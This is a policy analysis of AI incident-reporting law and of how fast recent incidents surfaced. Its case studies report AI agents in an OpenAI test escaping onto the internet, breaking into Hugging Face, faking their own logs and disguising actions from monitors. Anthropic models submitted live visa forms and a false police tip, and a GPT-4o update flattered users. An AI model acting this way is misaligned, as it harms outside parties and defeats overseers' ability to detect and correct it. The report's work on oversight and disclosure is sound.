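The United States has no federal law that generally requires AI companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Some general laws can still apply. For example, every state requires companies to notify people of certain leaks of personal data, and listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.

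The four-business-day deadline for reporting to investors starts only when the company decides that an incident is material. Suppose that a monitor flags an alarming transcript on 1 March, an engineer reads it on 20 March, and lawyers decide on 10 April that it describes a material incident. Under a rule like the US road regulator's, unverified information is enough to start the clock, so a five-day report would be due on 6 March. If California counts the engineer's reading as the discovery, its 15 days end on 4 April. The report to investors would be due last, in mid-April, even though its deadline is the shortest of the three.

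In October 2026 the federal government took three steps towards a reporting system of its own. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers they must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The next day, three agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing.

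The first of these steps is a demand without legal force, because the task force has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Even so, Michael has vowed to use tools including export controls against companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. This threat may persuade a company to report a major break-in to the government, but the company would still have to guess which smaller events to report and how soon.

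The task force could answer those questions. It has 120 days to advise on the federal government's role, reportedly including how companies should report incidents (Wasinger and Yang, 2026, *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*). Its advice is due in about February 2027. Congress is also considering a bill that would require reports of behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

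The voluntary practices have the broadest definition of any of these measures. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), defines a "control incident" as an event in which an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If a criminal tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so those actions don't count as the primary cause of a control incident.

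One recent case shows how broad this definition is. An Anthropic model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model went to the State Department's live website and used the real form. Hoefer reports that it submitted 20 unfinished visa applications in May and August, and that the department processed none of them. Nobody was hurt and no system was compromised, so the incident would not meet California's or New York's threshold. Yet the model had done something nobody told it to do on a live government website, which is the kind of event the practices are meant to catch. Anthropic voluntarily told the government about it.

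### Whether the Hugging Face break-in was reportable

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It was the most serious AI incident disclosed by then, but California did not require OpenAI to report it. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold".

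Most of California's definition clearly didn't fit the break-in. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below the level of a catastrophe, which SB 53 sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The provision on deception comes closest, since Mission Local reports that some of the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. A company must report such deception if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills rather than their honesty, so the faked logs arguably meet the first condition. Whether OpenAI had to report them then depends on the second, which is a matter of judgement.

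A spokesperson for the emergency office defended the outcome, saying the law was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That is reasonable when the company is the victim, as when a criminal steals an employee's password, but much less persuasive when the company's own model is the attacker. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the break-in would have fallen under SB 1047, a stricter bill he also wrote, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

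OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. One dispute is over Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the exemption applies because the test was internal and the model unreleased, and that Article 55 covers only providers of models already on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, takes the same view in comments to Euronews, which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises. He calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

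The Commission reads the law differently. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but an escape hardly fits the Act's definition of such testing, which is something a provider does to gather data about a system used for its intended purpose. The Commission's reading would also make the duty to report depend on whom the agents attacked. OpenAI would have owed no report for the same failure if the agents had broken into a company with no connection to Europe.

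The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association, argues more simply that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, so its provider already had reporting duties. This argument doesn't require a broad reading of the exemption, but its strength depends on how much that model contributed to the break-in. It also wouldn't apply if every model involved were unreleased, and companies often run their most demanding tests before release.

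The other dispute is over whether the break-in was severe enough to be a "serious incident" under the Act. Fischer and Presta note that it arguably wasn't, because it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they aren't binding. The code of practice is clearer, since it lists cyberattacks among the breaches that companies should report within five days. OpenAI had signed the code, so it had promised to report such breaches whether or not the Act required it. A developer that hadn't signed could more easily have left the break-in unreported.

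In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) concludes that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. This seems the most defensible reading because a released model took part.

According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report about agents that targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, or about others that used a German-language website as a message board. The Commission knew about the RubyGems case anyway, after independent researchers had made it public. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

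Hennis, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI had reported the German website. He also noted that the Commission would not give the date of the report it had received. Outsiders can hardly check whether reports arrived on time when they can't agree on which reports exist.

### Proposals to widen reporting

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from an AI governance think tank, makes seven recommendations:

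- Require reports of near misses.
- Include incidents during training, testing and internal use.
- Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases.
- Make it easier to tell which agent, and whose, did something.
- Specify which data companies must preserve.
- Test "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
- Make developers plan and carry out fixes, and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

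The case for reporting near misses is strongest when the early warnings come from inside one company. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, well before the break-in. A near-miss rule might have required it to tell a regulator then, though only if someone at the company had recognised the activity as a risk. Hennis found that three measures in the EU's code already mention near misses, including one under which companies must reassess their whole safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. But companies track near misses themselves and don't have to report each one.

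Including internal use would close the gap that Küsters identifies. He points out that aviation's independent investigators cover test flights as well as certified aircraft, and suggests that the Commission could use the code of practice or new guidance to clarify how companies should report incidents in testing. That would be faster than amending the Act, but it would bind companies only as far as the code and guidance do now. A change to state law could go further. Illinois already names development among the activities it regulates, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), although the main disclosure duties still depend on deployment.

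Independent investigations matter because a company can limit what a voluntary one examines. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face case with OpenAI's permission. OpenAI restricted them to events between 26 June and 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They could explain much about the agents, but could not judge whether OpenAI should have stopped them in May.

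### Objections and replies

A common complaint about broad reporting duties is that they create too much work. In the earlier example, a chatbot's filter blocked 30,000 dangerous answers a month. If every block had to be reported as a near miss, and each report took two hours, as the US road regulator estimates for its crash reports, the company would need about 375 full-time staff to write them. The EU's 36-person unit would have to read all 30,000 each month.

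A sensible definition of a near miss avoids most of this. Routine blocks would fall outside the federal agencies' definition, because a filter that works as intended does not create a foreseeable risk of losing control of an agent. The agencies also advise companies to score incidents and near misses by severity, so a regulator could ask for full reports above a certain score and monthly totals below it. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that governments should build infrastructure that makes reports cheaper to file, which would help smaller companies most.

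Confidentiality is harder to deal with. A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and Hoefer warns that a plaintiff or prosecutor could use the same facts. The report may also reveal trade secrets or an unpatched security hole. Under the EU's code, reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but a court could still rely on what the report describes. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, which protects companies from competitors and journalists but also prevents outsiders from checking the reports.

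Safe harbour would go further by limiting the penalties for companies that report promptly, but a careless company could use it to escape punishment. Aviation's version limits that risk by excluding crimes, accidents and recent offenders. An AI version could protect reports of near misses while leaving companies liable for harm to others. GovAI recommends only a pilot, which seems right, since nobody knows how much more candid the protection would make companies.

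Companies also worry about reporting too soon and getting the facts wrong. Fischer and Presta report that after one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government website, the company waited to finish its own investigation before telling the government, and later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Early reports will contain mistakes, but regulators can allow for that. Both EU duties let a company send what it knows and correct it later. If the first report stayed confidential until the company had time to check it, a false alarm would do less damage, but the public would be uninformed for longer.

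A wider duty could also produce a lot of bad data. Matias and Zhang point out that there are no agreed standards for reporting or analysing AI incidents, so two companies could describe the same event in ways that no analyst could compare. They add that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results, can give models an incentive to mislead investigators. The faked logs in the Hugging Face case show that this is a practical problem. Hoefer notes that the federal practices call for logs that are hard to tamper with, and a rule on preserving data would stop companies from deleting them before an investigator arrives.

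These data rules work only if someone holds the data. If the duty to report begins when a company discovers an incident, the company also has a reason not to look closely, as carmakers with poor crash data do. Matias and Zhang warn that New York's law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. The problem is greatest for models that anyone can download, so they want reporting to cover the whole supply chain. A bank whose downloaded agent sends money to the wrong accounts would then have to report it, even if the developer never heard about it.

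## How long recent AI incidents took to surface

California's first yearly summary of AI incidents is not due until 2027, and the EU has set no date for one. For now, anyone measuring the delays has to work from individual cases. Four recent cases have enough public dates for this: a ChatGPT update that made it flatter users, the Hugging Face break-in, the forms that Anthropic's models submitted to real government websites, and the death of a teenager whose parents blame ChatGPT.

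| Incident | First event | Discovery | Who discovered it | Notice to authorities | Public disclosure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April | Users and OpenAI | None known | 29 April | First fix 27 April, old version restored by about 29 April |
| Hugging Face break-in | 11 July 2026 | 13–16 July by Hugging Face, 20 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face | Hugging Face told police by 16 July; OpenAI told the EU on an undisclosed date | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July and shut down the models by 29 July |
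| Visa forms | May and August 2026 | By 9 October | Anthropic | By 9 October | 9 October, without naming the website | Live internet access switched off for internal tests |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | By 7 October | Anthropic | 7 October | 9 October | Same as for the visa forms |
| Teenager's death (OpenAI disputes its role) | 11 April 2025 | After his death | His parents | None known before the lawsuit | Lawsuit of 26 August 2025 | Parental controls on 29 September 2025 |

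### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Many users complained, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that the chatbot had supported delusions.

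By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong. Late that night, staff tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a little under a year, or about one every 70 days, so under the steady-use formula about 93% of the harm was still avoidable. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a five-day fault could affect a very large number of people.

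Before the release, OpenAI had run four kinds of check.

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sets of test questions | Generally good | No test required for release measured flattery |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | People often like being flattered |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some thought the model felt "slightly off" | OpenAI gave more weight to the other results |
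| Safety tests | Did not block the release | They looked mostly for harm by malicious users |

The trial with users was unlikely to catch this fault because OpenAI judged the model partly by whether users approved of it. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the rewards in training, and it believes these ratings favoured agreeable answers. A larger trial would probably have produced the same wrong result, with less statistical uncertainty.

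The expert testers had the earliest evidence, before the full release, although they were more worried about the model's tone and style than about flattery itself. OpenAI had also been discussing the risk of flattery for some time and had researchers studying emotional reliance, but its release checks covered neither. It released the model anyway and later described that decision as "the wrong call". The five-day count therefore leaves out an earlier warning that OpenAI overruled.

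OpenAI had not announced the update, and its release notes gave few details. Users still noticed the problem because millions of them could compare the chatbot with the version they had used a few days before.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity test on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

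| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the start of the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note on what becomes an unauthorised message board | −60 |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices some of this activity | −46 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue | −14 |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service | −6 |
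| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | −4 |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | 5 |
| 19 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to investigate | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | 10 |

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to find the attack. The attackers had moved through its systems over a weekend. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, puts the discovery "earlier this week", so detection took between two and five days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that it lost some time because of the weekend. It reported the break-in to law enforcement but could not say whose AI was responsible.

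On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI received a separate alert about the agents' activity on its own internal network. While investigating that alert, staff found login credentials for Hugging Face and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. Until then, Hugging Face had not known what caused the break-in. OpenAI had records of the cause but had not linked them to the break-in.

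OpenAI then made its role public two days after the alert, but it had been much slower to act on the earlier warnings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July were unaware of what the company's team had seen in late May. Staff treated the July incident as a security breach. They took the affected service offline, removed the exposed credentials and blocked the known weaknesses, and the tests resumed two days later. By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board. The repairs addressed particular software weaknesses but not why the agents kept looking for them.

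OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Acting on the first signal would have given it more than six weeks before the break-in, and acting on the second would have given it two weeks. If the law had covered near misses and defined notice as broadly as the US road regulator does, what the team saw in late May would probably have triggered a reporting deadline. With a five-day limit, the report would have been due around the end of May. The legal think tank LawAI says it is "far from clear" whether any law required a report even after the break-in.

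Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. If the harm built up evenly over that period, stopping the agents after 24 hours would have prevented 60% of it (1 − 1/2.5), and stopping them after nine days would have prevented none. In a letter of 31 July, the leaders of the House cybersecurity subcommittee complained that OpenAI had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time" (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Real-time detection is a demanding standard, but for an attack this short, much slower detection can only help prevent later attacks.

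*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best outside check on the agents' behaviour. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, and they spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They found that more than 50 agents had joined the second message board within a few hours of its first message on the evening of 8 July. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 700 were taking part in the attack. The attack was almost over by Monday, when an engineer who left work on Friday could have returned.

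Their investigation is much weaker evidence of when OpenAI knew what, because it did not cover May and the researchers did not see the company's technical report before it came out. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the dates of the missed warnings. The dates are probably accurate, since they embarrass the company, but there could have been other warnings that it has not found or mentioned. The agents' own records are also imperfect. The researchers had to reconstruct the timing of messages, and in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had successfully disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale.

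OpenAI disclosed the incident in stages. Its first statement, on 21 July, described the attack on Hugging Face. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that agents had also used accounts on four other services during the incident. The technical report, published on 26 August, included the dates of the missed warnings. Recording only the first disclosure date can make a company's reporting look faster than it was.

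### Forms on real websites

In the Hugging Face case, the victim had its own security team. The organisations that received unwanted forms from Anthropic's models either did not notice a problem or did not trace the forms to an AI company. They learned the cause when Anthropic told them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed these cases on 9 October, including the one involving the visa applications described in the previous section. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model submitted one application in May and 19 in August. The May application therefore became public after 131 to 161 days, and the August ones after 39 to 69.

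If Anthropic had discovered the first application by the end of July and changed the test, it could have prevented 19 of the 20 applications. The one form in May was harmless, but detecting it promptly would have been valuable because the model kept repeating the same mistake.

The other case began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders and filled in the form as though it were a possible witness. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model said it recalled seeing "someone matching the description", although the website contained no description.

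Police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police department called the "two-month" delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", though by the published dates it was closer to three months. The department also said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and told technology companies to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

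Anthropic blames a gap in its instructions. It had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but not to avoid forms in general. The company describes most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", meaning the model works around an obstacle when it should stop, although that fits the visa forms better than the police tip. It says the cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed earlier in the year.

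That is a fair description of the outcome, but Anthropic was partly lucky. A spam filter it didn't control kept the tip from reaching detectives, who might otherwise have spent time on it or bothered an innocent person. The filter also made early discovery less likely, because a detective who followed up the tip might have asked who sent it.

The police criticised the delays in detecting and reporting the tip together, but the two delays need different remedies. If Anthropic found the tip on 1 October, it took 75 days to detect and six to report, and the company needs better monitoring. If it found the tip on 1 August, it took 14 days to detect and 67 to report, and a legal deadline would have helped far more than better monitoring. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these", which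 suggests that detection was at least part of the problem. Switching off access is a blunt remedy, like Waymo's restrictions on where its cars could drive, but it works immediately and is easy to verify.

### A death and the lawsuits that followed

When a chatbot harms someone in mental distress, the only evidence may be a private conversation. Often the person being harmed is the only one outside the company who can read it.

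A 16-year-old Californian died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents found his conversations with ChatGPT afterwards and sued OpenAI on 26 August, 137 days after his death. They allege in *Raine v. OpenAI* that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI's software had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but the company did not step in. OpenAI denies that it caused his death.

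On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls on 29 September, 34 days after the suit and 171 days after the death. The timing suggests that the lawsuit sped up their release, though OpenAI may already have been working on some of them.

The 137 days are counted from the death, the only clear date in the case. According to the complaint, the boy began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to confide in it over the following months. If so, any harm would have started well before April and could have gone unnoticed outside OpenAI for most of a year.

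OpenAI released the flattering update 13 days after he died, so it cannot have contributed to his death. But in explaining the update on 2 May, OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, and said that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus. The company had therefore publicly recognised this kind of risk nearly four months before the lawsuit, though this does not show that anyone there knew about his death.

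State governments took longer to sue. In 2026, more than eight months after the boy's death, several attorneys general sued over alleged harm to chatbot users. Their lawsuits cover many people, so the gap doesn't measure how quickly officials responded to one death. Proving a widespread problem also takes longer than suing over a single case, because a state has to collect many cases first.

### Which harms surfaced fastest

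In these cases, behaviour visible to millions of people surfaced within days, rare actions by AI agents took weeks or months to surface, and private psychological harm emerged mainly through the courts.

| Kind of harm | Case | Days to discovery | Days to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible to many users | Flattering update | 3 | 5 |
| Rare agent action | Hugging Face break-in | 2–5 by the victim, 9 by OpenAI | 5 |
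| Rare agent action | August visa forms | At most 69 | 39–69 |
| Rare agent action | False police tip | At most 81 | 83 |
| Rare agent action | May visa form | At most 161 | 131–161 |
| Private psychological harm | Teenager's death | Not known | 137 |

The dates only partly support the idea that rarer harms take longer to surface. Whether someone outside the AI company noticed the harm and recognised it as a problem seems to explain the delays better. The Hugging Face break-in was rare, but it surfaced as quickly as the flattering update because the victim was watching its own systems and knew that an intrusion was serious. The Philadelphia police had a record of the false tip from the first day but no reason to look at it.

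Severity probably matters too. A break-in on a company's servers sets off alarms, but a false tip or an unfinished application is so ordinary that the recipient would be unlikely to suspect it came from an AI company's tests. The fastest drug-safety warnings, by contrast, involved side effects that stood out because they were unusual.

The claim about courts is harder to test with these cases, because a death that led to a lawsuit will naturally appear to have surfaced through a court. A fair test would need a list of deaths like these and how each became public, including any that a company or coroner reported first. Still, families often have to raise the alarm because other users cannot see the conversation, and the person best placed to complain may be dead or may not recognise the harm. OpenAI has since estimated how many users show signs of distress, but no one can tell from a total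 when a particular person came to harm.

The law also allows long delays before a lawsuit. California generally gives families two years to sue over a wrongful death, so 137 days was fairly quick. If a family took the full two years and the company replaced its model every 57 days, the company would go through nearly 13 versions before the family sued.

In three of the four cases, the AI company had, or allegedly had, an earlier warning. Expert testers disliked the GPT-4o update, an OpenAI team saw agents misbehaving in May, and software allegedly flagged the teenager's messages. Measuring the delay in these cases only from the first event to the company's discovery makes the company look better than it should, because some of the time passed between a warning and a decision by someone with the authority to act on it.

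### Incidents that have not surfaced

The table leaves out incidents that nobody has noticed or that a company has kept to itself, because they have no disclosure date. The true delays are therefore longer than the table suggests, as with drug-safety reports.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, gives some idea of how many incidents may be missing from the public record. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, about two-thirds were not public. If each of the 27 had come to light within ten days, their median delay would be at most ten days, but the median for the full group could not yet be calculated because more than half of the incidents would still be undisclosed.

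These figures are allegations, and the undisclosed incidents may be minor or may include several that OpenAI would count as one. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI refused to give details about the "full universe of incidents" it knew of. The attorney general's office announced its investigation in September, so the state learned even the number of incidents at least partly by investigating.

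The right truncation described earlier also makes recent incidents look as though they surface faster than older ones. An incident from May 2026 that was known by early December took at most about seven months to surface. If some harms take 18 months to surface, those that began after early June 2025 have not appeared yet.

Companies also don't find all of their own incidents. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the EU's AI Office, discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The incident might still be unknown if those researchers had been studying something else.

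The published record is also biased toward long delays, because a company that catches a misbehaving agent within an hour may fix the problem and never publish anything, while a long delay can itself become the news, as it did in Philadelphia. Leaving out unpublished incidents certainly makes the delay before *public disclosure* look too short. The effect on how long companies seem to take to discover incidents themselves is less certain, since the missing cases could include both very quick catches and incidents that nobody has found.

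Searching old records can uncover some of the missing cases. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. If these involved ten transcripts in total, a reviewer who read a million random transcripts would have had only a 2% chance of seeing any of them, so a search on this scale has to rely on software. If a company published when each incident it found this way happened and when its staff first noticed it, outsiders could calculate a discovery delay that did not depend on which incidents had reached the news.

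Such a search still finds only what its designers thought to look for, in records that the company kept and nobody altered. Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to conceal evidence in its cybersecurity incidents, so those records are probably reliable. But OpenAI's agents disguised some of their actions, so a search of their transcripts could miss the behaviour it was meant to find.

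## Faster channels and what they get wrong

Regulators can learn about harm from AI without waiting for companies to file incident reports. Companies analyse their users' conversations, editors collect news stories, users complain, and researchers and employees find faults. These channels can be much faster than official ones, but each gives a distorted picture of how much harm there is.

| Channel | Likely delay | Who can see the data | Main error |
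|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' analysis of live use | Days or weeks inside the company, up to several months before publication | The company and the outsiders it chooses | Shows signs of harm but not what happened to the person |
| News databases | However long the press takes, plus editing | Everyone | Overstates newsworthy harms |
| Complaints | Days for one complaint, months for a pattern | The company or agency that receives them | Misses people who don't know they have been harmed |
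| Medical records and insurance claims | Months or years | Hospitals and insurers | Seldom shows whether anyone used AI |
| Outside testing | None, if testers find the fault before anyone is hurt | The testers, then whoever they tell | Shows what can go wrong but not how often |
| Employees' warnings | None, if someone acts on them | Managers | Managers may ignore them |

### Summarising millions of conversations

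Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts looked for known kinds of behaviour. The company built another tool, Clio, to reveal patterns that nobody had predicted. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it does this without showing anyone the conversations:

1. An AI model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
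2. Software turns each answer into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers.
3. The software discards any group that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of answers from each remaining group and writes a title and short summary, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any that still reveal something private.
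6. The software sorts the groups into broader categories for staff to browse.

Suppose a woman tells the chatbot that her new tablets make her dizzy, and names her doctor and her village. The first step might reduce her message to "asks about side effects of a medicine". An analyst would see a group of conversations with a similar title and how many it contains, but not the message itself.

The method costs $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, which is cheap enough to use often. When Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 19,476 invented conversations, it assigned 94% to the right category.

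Anthropic also uses Clio to enforce its rules. When it does, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic found a network of accounts producing search-engine spam this way, although none of the conversations broke the rules on its own. Clio also revealed mistakes in Anthropic's safety filters, which had flagged CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

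Unlike a targeted search, Clio can find an unexpected problem if many people share it, but it can miss a single case of extreme misuse because one case would not form a group.

The analysis can reach the public fairly quickly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to look for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. It covered 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 and was published about six weeks later. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and about one in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. In most cases, the researchers could not tell whether the conversation had changed what the user believed or did.

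They also found a rise in potentially harmful conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, when Anthropic released new models. But they measured this trend only in conversations that users had chosen to rate. The models may have got worse, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Users also gave the potentially harmful conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that relied on ratings could mistake a growing problem for an improvement.

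Outside researchers have waited longer for results. In a pilot that began in February 2026, researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic published early results in August in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), two to five months after the conversations. The company acknowledged that the pilot was slow; its staff had reviewed every group description before sharing it.

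The outside researchers could not read the conversations, so they had trouble spotting mistakes in the summaries. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model asked to find a problem in every conversation will find one, however trivial. The summaries also tend to be uncharitable, so a conversation in which the model agrees with the user may end up in a group labelled "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data produce different groups, so Anthropic advises against using group sizes to measure how common a harm is. It recommends counting with fixed categories that include an option for "nothing notable".

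### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published the best-known attempt to count users in distress, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. The last column below shows its percentages multiplied by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* does the same calculation for the first two rows.

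| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. The message figure for suicide is also defined more broadly than the user figure, since it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

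OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each kind of distress, asked outside clinicians to review them, and used them to estimate how often the signs appeared in real conversations. It published no error rates for its detection system, and these matter a great deal when the signs are rare. Suppose that 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector finds 90% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 630 people correctly and about 9,990 wrongly. Counting the flags would give a rate of 1.06%, about 15 times the true rate. OpenAI makes a similar point about medical tests for rare diseases, and warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

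Even an accurate count would not show how many people ChatGPT had harmed, since some were already ill when they turned to it, and it may have helped some of them.

OpenAI also said that responses from an updated GPT-5 fell short of its standards 65% to 80% less often than those from the 15 August version. It published this figure 73 days after that version came out. The company measured its own product against its own definitions, and the clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A large improvement is plausible, but outsiders can't check its size.

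Distress may be detected faster than anyone can respond to it. The few people who review disturbing ChatGPT conversations have fallen behind, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning in a week, OpenAI would need 2,500 full-time reviewers for that category alone.

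### Databases built from news stories

Anyone can submit a published report to the AI Incident Database through a web form, and an editor decides whether it describes an alleged harm or near harm involving AI. The editors group reports about the same event into one entry and record who developed the system, who used it and who was harmed. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, counted 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database's 10 March 2025 version.

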